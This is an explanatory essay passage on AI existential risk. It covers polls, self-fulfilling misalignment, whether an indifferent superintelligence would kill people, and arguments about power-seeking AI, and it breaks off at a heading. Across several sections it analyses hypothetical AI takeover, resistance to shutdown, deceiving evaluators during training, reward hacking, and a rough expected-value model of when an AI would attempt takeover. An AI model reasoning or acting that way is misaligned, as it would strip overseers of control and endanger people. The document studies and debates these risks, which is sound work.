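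Swoboda and colleagues then ask whether each effect happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would draw attention from present harms. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction for why investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models, roughly the opposite of what we would expect if talk of extinction drew attention from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues judge the claims "largely unsupported", but grant that there may be trade-offs, since removing bias from training data might do nothing to prevent extinction.

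Their examples show that politicians kept working on present harms, but not how much more they would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. Risto Uuk also works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, so he is not wholly neutral.

#### Testing the idea on readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how news about AI affects individual readers' judgements. They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing.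 Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

As expected, the existential headlines raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and a statistically weaker 0.12 in the third. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, those ratings should have fallen.

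One result fits the distraction argument. In the second study, people who read the existential headlines rated the *impact* of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction for the many hypotheses tested. The larger third study found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. The reported figures imply a margin of error from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so any distraction there was probably small.

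Rating scales may also miss the distraction that critics fear. A participant can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but parliaments and newspapers have limited time and space to divide between them. The experiments measured opinions after a single set of headlines and did not test how years of coverage affect legislators, editors or funders.

Hoes and Gilardi found that participants consistently thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones. When Hoes announced the paper, she called the existential danger "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, described that label as "totally inappropriate". The label does not affect the data, but it is another case of dismissing a risk because it resembles fiction.

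### What the public thinks

On 30 September 2026, about three weeks after Coxon's resignation, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of American adults were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Asked "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?", 38% said they were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, while 14% were not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all.

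The words "could potentially" cover even unlikely outcomes. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 in 1,000 might reasonably be very concerned, so the poll does not show that 73% of Americans think a catastrophe is likely.

Wording matters in other surveys too. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys with randomly selected participants, three of which show how much the question can change the results.

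| Survey, 2026 | Negative answer | Positive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | 52% more concerned than excited | 9% more excited than concerned |
| Quinnipiac, March | 55% expect more harm than good | 34% expect more good than harm |
| Ipsos, October | 17% "extremely bad" for society | 2% "extremely good" for society |

Pew offered a middle answer, which 37% chose, and that helps explain why so few chose the positive one. Still, all five surveys found more negative views than positive ones. Roser left out polls of volunteers who sign up online, because such polls can be very inaccurate. One found that 20% of young Americans agreed with the claim that the Holocaust was a myth, while Pew found 3% with a random sample. Hoes and Gilardi also used online volunteers, but they assigned people to headlines at random, so their comparisons between groups are more reliable than their overall averages.

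These polls give little support to the idea that films are behind the worry. Pew found about two worried Americans for every excited one in 2021 and more than five by 2026, even though *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* had been around for decades. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries, although Hollywood films play in most of the world (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). When Quinnipiac asked Americans which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents, the danger the films depict.

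Politics seems to affect concern about AI more than science fiction does. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that in 2023, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By 2026, the figure had risen to 61% among liberals but was almost unchanged, at 44%, among conservatives. Both groups had access to the same films, so films are an unlikely explanation for this gap. Because YouGov surveys online volunteers, the gap is more informative than the exact percentages.

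### Could the stories make AI more dangerous?

Fiction might affect the danger itself, as well as people's judgement of it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, first learn by predicting the next word in an enormous collection of text, a stage called pretraining. That text includes novels about murderous computers and essays warning that AI will deceive its makers. In the next stage, post-training, developers train the model to behave as a helpful assistant. A model trained on thousands of accounts of AI turning on people might learn that this is how an AI behaves. Researchers call this possibility self-fulfilling misalignment.

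In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch, varying only the text about AI in the training data. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI produced noticeably more misaligned behaviour, while adding documents about AI behaving well cut the models' misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Filtering out most of the text about AI also lowered misalignment, according to a forum summary of the paper.

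Post-training reduced these differences but did not remove them. When the researchers then trained the models further on harmless material, the models partly returned to their earlier rates of misalignment. If a company relies on post-training alone, misaligned behaviour could therefore return after a customer adapts the model for an ordinary task.

The models were small compared with the leading systems of 2026, with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The researchers also used a high concentration of artificial text, and a misalignment score on a test does not show that a model would try to seize power. They did not separate fiction from news and research. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* points out that models are also trained on discussions of AI safety, so serious warnings could contribute to the problem as much as fiction such as *The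 Terminator*.

Hostile behaviour that a model learned from novels would do as much damage as hostile behaviour from any other source. It might be easier to prevent, though, because developers choose the text used to train their models. Tice and colleagues recommend choosing it to improve alignment as well as ability, which would not require anyone to stop writing about dangerous machines.

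## Would an AI that did not care about people kill them?

Many researchers worry more about a powerful AI that is indifferent to people than about one that hates or needs them, as machines in science fiction usually do. An indifferent AI could kill people much as builders destroy an anthill when they lay foundations. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but you are made of "atoms which it can use for something else".

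Suppose a superintelligence has taken control. It no longer needs people to make its chips or run its power stations, and more matter and energy would help it reach its goals. Each of these assumptions can be disputed, but someone who accepts them can still ask why the AI would bother to kill anyone.

### The argument from indifference

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an AI that placed no value on people's survival would have reason to kill them for any gain, however small. Living things contain usable energy, and taking it would let the AI carry out its plans slightly sooner. Even a small head start would help, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies permanently out of reach.

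The Sun holds vastly more energy than the living world, but the AI can take both, as long as harvesting living things yields more energy than it uses. Soares argues that even if the AI took only the sunlight, people would die because the Earth would freeze.

Soares also argues that an AI might kill people because, having built one superintelligence, they might build another that could threaten the first. He thinks the AI would find it easier to kill everyone than to police them indefinitely.

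### How much energy is in living things?

Soares correctly recalled that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area, though he warned that he had not done the calculation for years.

Living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, nearly all of it on or under land. Dry plant matter is roughly half carbon and releases about 19 megajoules (MJ) per kilogram when it burns, which makes 38 MJ per kilogram of carbon. The total is

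5.5 × 10¹⁴ kg × 38 MJ/kg ≈ 2.1 × 10²² joules.

Land covers about 1.49 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so the average square metre holds about 140 MJ. Sunlight at ground level averages around 185 watts per square metre over day, night and the seasons, or 16 MJ a day, so it delivers 140 MJ in 8.8 days. Plants alone hold about 450 billion tonnes of the carbon, and counting only them lowers the figure to about seven days.

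But living things took years to store that energy and can be burned only once. A power station that turned 35% of the heat into electricity would get 49 MJ from the average square metre of ground. A 20% efficient solar panel covering the same area would produce 3.2 MJ a day, and would exceed that total in just over two weeks.

The biosphere contains very little energy compared with what the Sun releases. *Welfare Biology and AI* gives the Sun's output as 3.846 × 10²⁶ watts. At that rate, the Sun releases as much energy in 54 millionths of a second as all living things contain. Human bodies hold less than 0.03% of the energy in living things. An AI might burn forests for fuel before it had built much else, but it would hardly need them after that.

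### Taking the sunlight

The Sun is a far more valuable resource. *On Eating the Sun* points out that it contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth. An AI that wanted as much energy as possible might surround it with a Dyson swarm, an enormous number of solar collectors in orbit. This would require no new physics, but nobody has attempted engineering on that scale.

Whether the Earth would then freeze depends on what the AI did with the energy. Computers turn electricity into heat, and the swarm would have to radiate that heat away as infrared. If the collectors orbited closer to the Sun than the Earth does, about as much power as before would flow outwards, and the Earth might stay fairly warm. If the AI stored the energy or used it to launch spacecraft, less heat would reach the Earth and the planet would cool. In either case the sky would be dark and crops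 would fail, because plants cannot live on infrared.

An AI collecting the Sun's light could leave a gap for the Earth, which intercepts only about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of that light. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (Yudkowsky, 2024) compares this to asking the French billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion fortune. Arnault could easily afford it, but that gives him no reason to pay.

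Readers objected that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, so anyone who expected a little generosity from him would have been right. One added that humanity would only be asking to keep what it already had. Yudkowsky was making the narrower point that the size of the solar system protects nobody unless the AI cares somewhat about what lives on Earth.

Keeping everyone's body running takes only about 800 gigawatts, or two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output. In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the AI would still have to prefer human survival to everything else it could do with those 800 gigawatts. Similarly, most people don't feed sugar to the nearest anthill, though they could easily afford to.

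### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, replied underneath Soares's essay. He thought an AI takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, but he disagreed with Soares about why. He guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources available to it by killing everyone.

Most of that gain comes from speed. An AI that kept the Earth habitable would have to industrialise more slowly, and Christiano guessed that this would delay it by about a month. He called the energy gained from harvesting the biosphere "a rounding error" compared with this delay. As a rough check, the region that a spacecraft leaving today could ever reach has a radius of about 16.5 billion light-years, which shrinks by about one light-year a year. Its volume therefore falls by about 3 parts in 16.5 billion a year, or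 1 part in 66 billion a month, which is within Christiano's range.

Sparing people would take so little from the AI that a very weak preference can decide whether they live. Suppose the AI values everything it could do with the reachable universe at 1, and would lose a billionth of that by sparing people. If it values human survival at a millionth, survival is worth a thousand times what it would lose. If it slightly dislikes having people around, at minus a millionth, it kills them even when doing so gains it nothing else. It kills them to gain that billionth only if it values their survival at less than that.

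Christiano doubted that any realistic mind would be so indifferent. A trillionth of the world's annual output is about $100, and people willingly spend far more on protecting wild places or respecting gods they don't believe in. An AI's preferences would probably be messy too, and they would have formed around the civilisation that made it. In a separate exchange with Soares, Christiano argued that humans, our only example of an intelligent species, care a little about what weaker creatures want, and that AI systems learn by imitating humans.

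Soares replied that he was only explaining what a wholly indifferent AI would do. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans, but he expected it to build an improved version of that thing. He compared this to people who would preserve nature but also remove the suffering of wild animals. The AI might create many contented human-like beings without keeping any of us alive.

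Christiano's argument also depends on what "slight" concern is measured against. One of Yudkowsky's readers imagined an AI that would pay a dollar for each person's survival. If it were dismantling the Earth, a habitat with air and food would cost far more than a dollar, and everyone would die. The argument works only if the AI cares about people at least slightly compared with everything it could have. A billionth of the reachable universe is a small share but still contains whole galaxies, so this is much more than caring slightly compared with one star.

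#### More likely ways to die

Christiano thought conflict was a more likely cause of death than indifference. If several AI systems were fighting for control, moving a couple of days faster might decide which won, even though it would hardly change the total resources they ended up with. Each would have a strong reason to industrialise without regard for the climate, or to seize what people needed to live. A relatively weak AI might also kill many people during a takeover, to carry out a threat or because it had no safer way to stop them fighting back.

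The same reasoning applies to Soares's worry about a rival superintelligence. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, argued that a powerful AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person on Earth, and that this would take few resources compared with feeding those people. An AI that had only just won control would find this much harder.

### What are the chances?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, added his own probabilities to the thread and later lowered them. He returned to the question in Redwood's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, written in autumn 2025. The following estimates all assume that misaligned AI has already taken over.

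| Estimate | Deaths on a huge scale | Everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | about 50% chance that billions die | no figure |
| Greenblatt, 2023 | 50% chance that over 99% die | about 33% |
| Greenblatt, revised | 40% chance that over half die, 20% that over 99% do | no figure |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | about half of all people die, on average | about 25% |

The revised figures imply at most a 20% chance of extinction, slightly below the 2025 estimate. Greenblatt calls both sets of numbers rough, so the difference means little.

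Most of the 2025 estimate depends on one guess. Greenblatt put the chance that an AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive at 85%, and the chance that a slight motive would not be enough at 20%. Together these give a 68% chance that the AI would have such a motive and that it would be enough. A slight motive might fail because the AI was too impatient to accept a month's delay or was racing against other AIs. The AI might also never get round to saving people, just as human organisations are bad at doing tasks that take little effort but are very low priority.

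One reader put the chance that an AI would care even slightly about people at no more than 10–15%. Replacing 85% with 12% lowers the product from about 70% to about 10%, and industrial expansion alone would then probably kill nearly everyone. Nobody has data that could settle which figure is closer to the truth.

Greenblatt's 85% rests partly on the possibility that an AI that cared nothing for humanity might later meet aliens who did, and who could pay it for having kept us alive. Many people will find this idea bizarre. Soares accepted that an AI might store scans of human brains to sell to aliens, but he regarded relying on the aliens' charity as a last resort. He and Yudkowsky remain far more pessimistic than Greenblatt. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. They compare their book's title to shouting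 "You'll die!" at a friend about to drink poison, even though a brilliant doctor might conceivably save the friend.

People might also survive only in grim conditions. Greenblatt notes that an AI with only a weak motive to keep people alive might boil the oceans and keep them in a shelter, or preserve them only as computer simulations of their brains, which could take as little as a trillionth of its resources. A permanent takeover would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

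### Cows, horses and ants

People who doubt that an AI would kill us often point out that humans have not killed all the cows. Soares answers that this is because we cannot yet turn a cow's atoms into something more useful than a cow. If cultured meat becomes cheap and good, the number of cows may fall sharply.

The horse population in the United States collapsed even though nobody hated horses. The country had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million by 1960, after cars and tractors had taken over their work. Those that remain survive largely because some people enjoy having them around, which is the kind of affection that Soares thinks we do not know how to build into an AI. But the example also supports Christiano's side, since fairly mild affection was enough to save millions of them.

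Grace (2023) argues in *We don't trade with ants* that ants could do useful work for people, and that we don't hire them because we can't tell them what we want or what we would pay. The title is a common reply to the suggestion that AI might trade with people, and it implies that ants have nothing to offer. But a million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, worth perhaps $3 in sugar, and Grace estimates that they could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for $5. They could also inspect pipes or dig tunnels.

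An AI could talk to us, so that obstacle would disappear. Even a creature with no skills can agree to move out of the way if asked, and asking may take less effort than killing it. But Grace concedes that AI may eventually do everything people can do, whereas ants can still get into places that we can't. If so, an AI would have no reason to hire us, even though it could easily talk to us.

### Could people earn their keep?

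Economists have a reason to think people would still find work. Under the law of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at everything. In an example from *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a person spends 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and trades it to the AI for two hamburgers, the person gets two hamburgers for the energy it takes them to make one, and the AI gets a video by spending 10 joules instead of 20.

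A person can do the job in which they have a comparative advantage and still not earn enough to eat. Imagine someone who can do four repairs or write one report in a day. An AI uses 2 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity for a repair and 0.1 kWh for a report. The person should do repairs, where the AI's lead is smaller. The AI would use 8 kWh to do the four repairs itself, so it gains by paying the person anything less than that. But the sunlight that grows a day's food for one person could produce about 48 kWh from solar panels. If food sells for what the panels would earn, the highest wage the AI would pay buys only a sixth of the food the person needs, and they starve.

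Yudkowsky makes the same point about horses, whose work was sometimes worth less than the hay they ate. The textbook calculation assumes that everyone's labour remains available, however little it earns.

The economist Noah Smith has a more careful argument, which *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* rejects. Smith argues that something will always limit the amount of AI, perhaps the supply of chips, so AI will do the work where its advantage is greatest and leave the rest to people. In the example above, suppose every repair tied up a machine that could otherwise have earned 15 kWh. A day of human repairs would then be worth at least 60 kWh, enough to pay for food. A shortage of chips would therefore help human workers, but a shortage of energy would not, because the land that grows their food could be producing energy instead.

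Property could protect people better than wages. Someone who owned the land that fed them could farm it, or rent it to an AI for 48 kWh a day and buy food with the rent, however little their labour was worth. *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* predicts that people will also own the AIs and spend the profits on things that other people make. After a takeover, though, people would own only what the AI allowed them to. Yudkowsky points out that Europeans in the Americas could often profit more from taking land than from trading with the people who lived on it.

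### Would an AI prefer to make a deal?

On a more hopeful view, even a misaligned AI would usually cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them. Most species with different interests coexist in one of these ways. Humans protect bees because they pollinate crops, swim around jellyfish and pay no attention to plankton. A more capable AI could kill people more easily, but it could also avoid them more easily, so we cannot assume that it would be more likely to kill.

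These examples reassure us only if the AI wants little of what we need. Human indifference is good for plankton because we have no use for most of the open ocean, but forest species often die out when we clear their habitat for farmland. An AI that avoided people would also leave resources behind, and the AI in Soares's argument wants all of them.

The law professor Peter Salib explained on the podcast AXRP (2025) that war uses up some resources and destroys others, so people and AIs could both do better by dividing what there is instead of fighting. For example, people might let the AIs have Jupiter.

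Suppose an AI and people can either divide 100 units of resources peacefully or fight a war that would destroy 30 units and leave the rest to the winner. An AI with a 60% chance of winning would expect 42 units from war, so it would prefer an even split, which gives it 50. With a 99% chance, it would expect about 69 units and demand at least that many. If it were certain to win and the war would destroy only one unit, it would have no reason to leave people more than one.

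A bargain looks most promising while AI is about as capable as people, because people could still fight back. Even a very unequal deal might save them, since one percent of the resources would be far more than they need to survive. But the AI would have to keep the bargain even after it had grown strong enough to break it while losing almost nothing.

Other AIs might hold it to the deal. If many systems shared power, they would probably want property rules, which might also cover people. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the rules would extend to people, noting that humans never respected the property rights of dodos. A commenter on Soares's essay added that the European colonial powers fought one another constantly, yet this did not save the people they colonised.

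However, an AI that is weaker than its neighbours has a reason to defend any rule that protects weak owners, because it might be the next to lose its property. That reason is much less compelling if the AIs can agree on a rule that protects every AI and leaves people out.

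## Why would an AI seek power over people?

The argument from indifference starts with an AI that has already taken control, but hardly anyone intends to build an AI that would do so. People who fear a takeover usually argue that an AI might seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. Someone who wants to cure cancer and someone who wants to collect vintage cars could both use more money. Similarly, an AI with the wrong goal could pursue it more effectively with more computers, more influence and fewer people able to switch it off.

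### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith turned this idea into an argument with six premises about the years up to 2070. Each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that beats the best people at work that brings power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. This AI also makes and carries out plans, and it understands what it could do with power over people. All these abilities have to come together. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, plans well but has no model of anything beyond the board.
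2. People have strong incentives to build such systems. For this to be true, planning and strategic understanding must be useful, or must at least come with the cheapest way of making something useful.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would do so but still look good enough to release. It isn't enough for safe AI to be difficult. Unsafe AI also has to be tempting.
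4. Some of the released systems do seek power, and together they cause more than a trillion dollars of damage. Their flawed goals have to meet circumstances that bring the flaws out.
5. The problem grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power. People have to fail to correct it, even after damage on that scale has warned them.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe. This is mostly a judgement about value, and someone who expected AI to run the world better than people do might reject it.

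Carlsmith first put the probability that all six claims are true at about 5%, and later raised it to above 10%. In 2021 people could reasonably doubt that there would be much demand for AI that plans, since tasks such as translation seemed to work without it. That demand is harder to doubt now that AI agents do long software jobs on their own. The main dispute is over whether safe systems are as hard to build as the argument requires, and whether unsafe ones would seek power.

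An AI with a flawed goal won't necessarily seek power. Carlsmith imagines an AI designed to supply electricity to two towns that supplies only one during certain storms. People in the other town might die, but engineers could shut the system down and repair it. The danger would be much greater if the AI broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or kept the engineers away from the controls. Nuclear contamination is also hard to clean up, but an AI like this could find ways to stop the people trying to fix the problem.

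### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that we cannot count on a sufficiently intelligent machine to realise that it ought to treat people well. His orthogonality thesis holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal", meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end, so a machine could be highly intelligent and use that skill only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

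Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, and Bostrom can accept that, because the man could still be brilliant at arranging his life around this preference. Even if there are moral truths that would move anyone who fully grasped them, a machine might plan superbly but lack the ability to grasp them.

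The thesis is about which minds are possible, and Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple mind might have no room for a complicated goal, and a mind with a strong desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis alone gives no reason to expect that a real AI will have a bad goal, because companies don't pick goals at random from all possible ones.

### The same means for many ends

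Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is about what we can expect intelligent agents to do even if we know almost nothing about their final goals. He argued that things such as survival, better thinking, better technology and more resources would help an agent to achieve many different goals in many different situations, so we should expect many intelligent agents to pursue them.

An AI would usually also have a reason to keep its present goals. Suppose an AI wants as many paperclips as possible, and its makers plan to make it want as few as possible. The change would probably lead to fewer paperclips, so the AI has a reason to prevent it. But an agent may sometimes have a reason to change its goals. For example, it might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others would trust it enough to make deals.

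The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had earlier called such tendencies "basic AI drives". Bostrom avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He points out that most people fill in their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. They do it to avoid trouble that would get in the way of nearly everything else they want. An AI could resist being switched off for the same sort of reason, without fearing death.

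Very simple systems already learn to control resources when doing so helps them. OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the teams only for hiding or finding, but they learned to seize the blocks and ramps and lock them in place. Carlsmith notes that it is unclear how much planning this involved, and that the researchers had not tried to discourage the behavior.

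Most people don't try to rule the world, although they are intelligent and have goals. Carlsmith answers this objection by arguing that power-seeking depends on how hard the power is to get. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. A superintelligence might easily gain power that is far beyond any person's reach.

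Companies raise a similar difficulty because they pursue goals, gather resources and have more capabilities than any individual. Grace and Young (2024) note in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* that anyone who fears competent agents with the wrong goals needs to explain why companies are not also an existential risk. Carlsmith answers that companies still depend on human abilities and take much of their direction from human values. A company made up entirely of AI would not have these limits.

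Carlsmith treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that could be false. Developers will penalise any power-seeking they see in training, and this might produce an AI that never considers such plans, even when its other goals are flawed. He calls this "a delicate dance", because the AI would have to understand how power could help it and consistently ignore that fact. Developers could also build AI that cares only about the next hour, so it would gain little from a plan that takes a year to work. But people want AI to run factories and companies, which requires planning further ahead.

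### Two ways to get the wrong goal

Developers usually cannot write down everything they want, so they reward something that tends to go with it. In an experiment Carlsmith describes, researchers wanted an AI to complete a boat race and rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the course. The AI learned to steer in circles, hitting the same blocks over and over. This is a misspecified reward, like the one that sent Niekum's robot up a ladder. Such mistakes are easy to fix in a game, but a more capable AI can earn the reward in ways its makers would never have thought of. An AI rewarded for work that people approve of may learn to hide the parts they would dislike.

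An AI can also learn the wrong goal from the right reward. Carlsmith imagines training an AI to reach the exit of a maze, where a green arrow always marks the exit. The AI might learn to seek the arrow instead, and would then follow it away from the exit if somebody moved it. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Training on more mazes with the arrow at the exit wouldn't help, because an AI seeking the arrow and one seeking the exit would behave identically and earn the same reward until a maze had the arrow somewhere else.

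It may be much harder to find a test that distinguishes a well-meaning AI from one that is only behaving well. The maze AI doesn't recognise the misplaced arrow as a test, but an AI that did recognise a test could pass it while keeping a different goal. Many different goals would give a strategically aware AI a reason to be helpful during training, since its makers are more likely to release a helpful system.

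### A theorem about keeping options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of instrumental convergence. The agents in their proof receive rewards based on the states they visit, as in reinforcement learning, a common method of training AI by trial and error.

Suppose an AI has to choose between two doors. The left door leads to one end state, where the AI will stay forever. The right door lets it choose among three such states. We know nothing about the AI's goals, so we draw a reward for each of the four states independently from the same distribution, with no ties. Each state then has a 1 in 4 chance of having the highest reward, so the best state is behind the right door three times in four. If there were 99 states behind the right door, the best state would be there 99 times in 100.

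If an AI can either be switched off or stay on in one of several ways, and it always chooses the option that best serves its goal, it will avoid shutdown for most possible goals, even if it doesn't value its own survival.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a position, roughly, as the reward an agent could expect to get from it, averaged over many possible goals. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is 1/2 behind the left door and 3/4 behind the right, where the AI can take the best of three. Choosing the door on the right is therefore "power-seeking" in their sense.

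The theorem doesn't require random rewards. Any four rewards, such as 10, 3, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four states in 24 orders. The 10 lies behind the left door in 6 and behind the right door in 18. Turner and colleagues prove that when one choice offers a copy of everything that another offers, at least as many of these rearrangements favour the larger choice as favour the smaller one. They apply the result to Pac-Man, where dying leads to one final screen and staying alive leads to thousands of possibilities. Under most assignments of rewards, avoiding the ghosts is best, even if the rewards look nothing like the game's real scoring.

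The proof assumes a finite number of states and an agent that always knows which state it is in and behaves optimally for its reward. Real AI systems see only part of the world and rarely behave optimally. The result about shutdown also assumes the agent cares about its average reward over the very long run. An agent that cared only about the next moment would ignore how many states it could reach later. Above all, the word "most" depends on counting every arrangement of rewards equally, whereas developers try to choose a good one.

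Seeking power is not always an agent's best choice. Suppose a long road leads to three end states and a short road leads to only two of them. The long road keeps more options open, but two times in three the best state is one the agent can reach sooner by the short road. Turner and colleagues use a case like this to make the point, and they also state that they have not proved that superintelligent AI will seek power.

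#### When absolute power is within reach

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, looked for a more general result, covering agents that face any finite series of choices and chance events and may rank the final outcomes in any way. He concluded that the idea that power is useful for most goals has some truth, but that we often can't say which option offers more power. For example, a laboratory and a television station would give an AI different abilities, so we couldn't predict which it would choose without knowing what it wanted. Prediction is easier when an agent has a good chance of absolute power, because an agent that could bring about any outcome could also get whatever the other options offered.

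Whether an AI has reason to attempt a takeover depends heavily on its chance of success. In a rough model, the AI scores its favourite outcome 1 and its least favourite 0. It can accept some ordinary outcome, or attempt a takeover that brings its favourite outcome with probability *p* and its least favourite otherwise. The attempt has an expected value of *p*, so the AI should try if it scores the ordinary outcome below *p*. If that score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, an AI should attempt a takeover under 90% of possible goals when the chance of success is 90%, but under only 10% of them when the chance is 10%. An AI that scored ordinary cooperation with people at 0.99 would not try in either case.

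The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has objected that random desires make certain choices more likely but don't guarantee them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid this difficulty by treating people's ability to override an AI as a disadvantage to it whatever its goal, so the argument doesn't depend on how goals are distributed. It still concedes that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction". We might know that power would help an AI without knowing whether this would outweigh everything else it cared about.

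### From useful to catastrophic

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that the leading arguments overlook this gap. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

- Power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
- Many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
- Many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power to such a degree that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose control.

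When Bostrom writes "implying", he infers what agents will pursue from what would be useful to them. But agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the others for one. Thorstad could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Most people pursue some money and power, but few rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to gain permanent control of humanity. Thorstad suggests that so few try partly because most people find world domination unappealing. Carlsmith's billion-dollar cheque doesn't test whether other values would restrain someone, because picking it up harms nobody.

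Thorstad argues that a misaligned AI could still have scruples about disempowering people, because misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but would threaten no one. To disempower humanity for the sake of its goals, an AI would have to care far too little about what people lost, or care so much about something else that it outweighed their loss.

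Thorstad accepts that AI systems learn wrong goals. One agent that had learned to open chests with keys began collecting the keys and ignoring the chests. But the agent was very simple, and he argues that a language model trained on text about nearly everything is much less likely to make such a mistake, because that text covers what keys are for.

Language models also understand moral limits. The computer scientist Stuart Russell once imagined a superintelligence that was told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gave every living person tumours so that it could run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to suppose that it was a superintelligence with the same sole aim. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone, it refused, explaining that the purpose was to save lives and end suffering, which his instruction had not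 mentioned.

#### Objections to the theorem

Thorstad also denies that the theorem of Turner and colleagues supports the catastrophic claim. They conjecture that the best policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but their proofs mainly concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. An AI could resist being switched off without trying to rule anyone. "Power" in the theorem only means being well placed to achieve one's goals, which might be to help humanity or save the whales. Thorstad adds, following Gallow, that disempowering people might reduce an AI's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

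He then asks what would happen if developers replaced the "off" state with Dreamland, a place an AI can never leave but where it can move freely among many harmless states, such as counting sheep. If 97 of these states are behind the left door and three ordinary states are behind the right, the best state will be in Dreamland 97 times in 100. If the theorem predicts behaviour, developers can remove the danger by telling AI systems about Dreamland. But if a clever AI would see that counting sheep for ever is much the same as being off, we can infer little from the number of states about what it would choose.

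Thorstad's last objection is that rearranging an agent's values doesn't show what the agent is likely to do. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Three quarters of the possible rearrangements of these values would make one of the crimes his best option. That doesn't mean he could easily have been a criminal, and adding more crimes to the list wouldn't make it more likely. Training shapes an AI's values too, though imperfectly.

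This is a convincing reason not to treat the theorem as a forecast. Turner and colleagues show what follows if an AI's goals are close to a random draw, but they cannot show how close to random training errors are.

#### What Thorstad's critique leaves open

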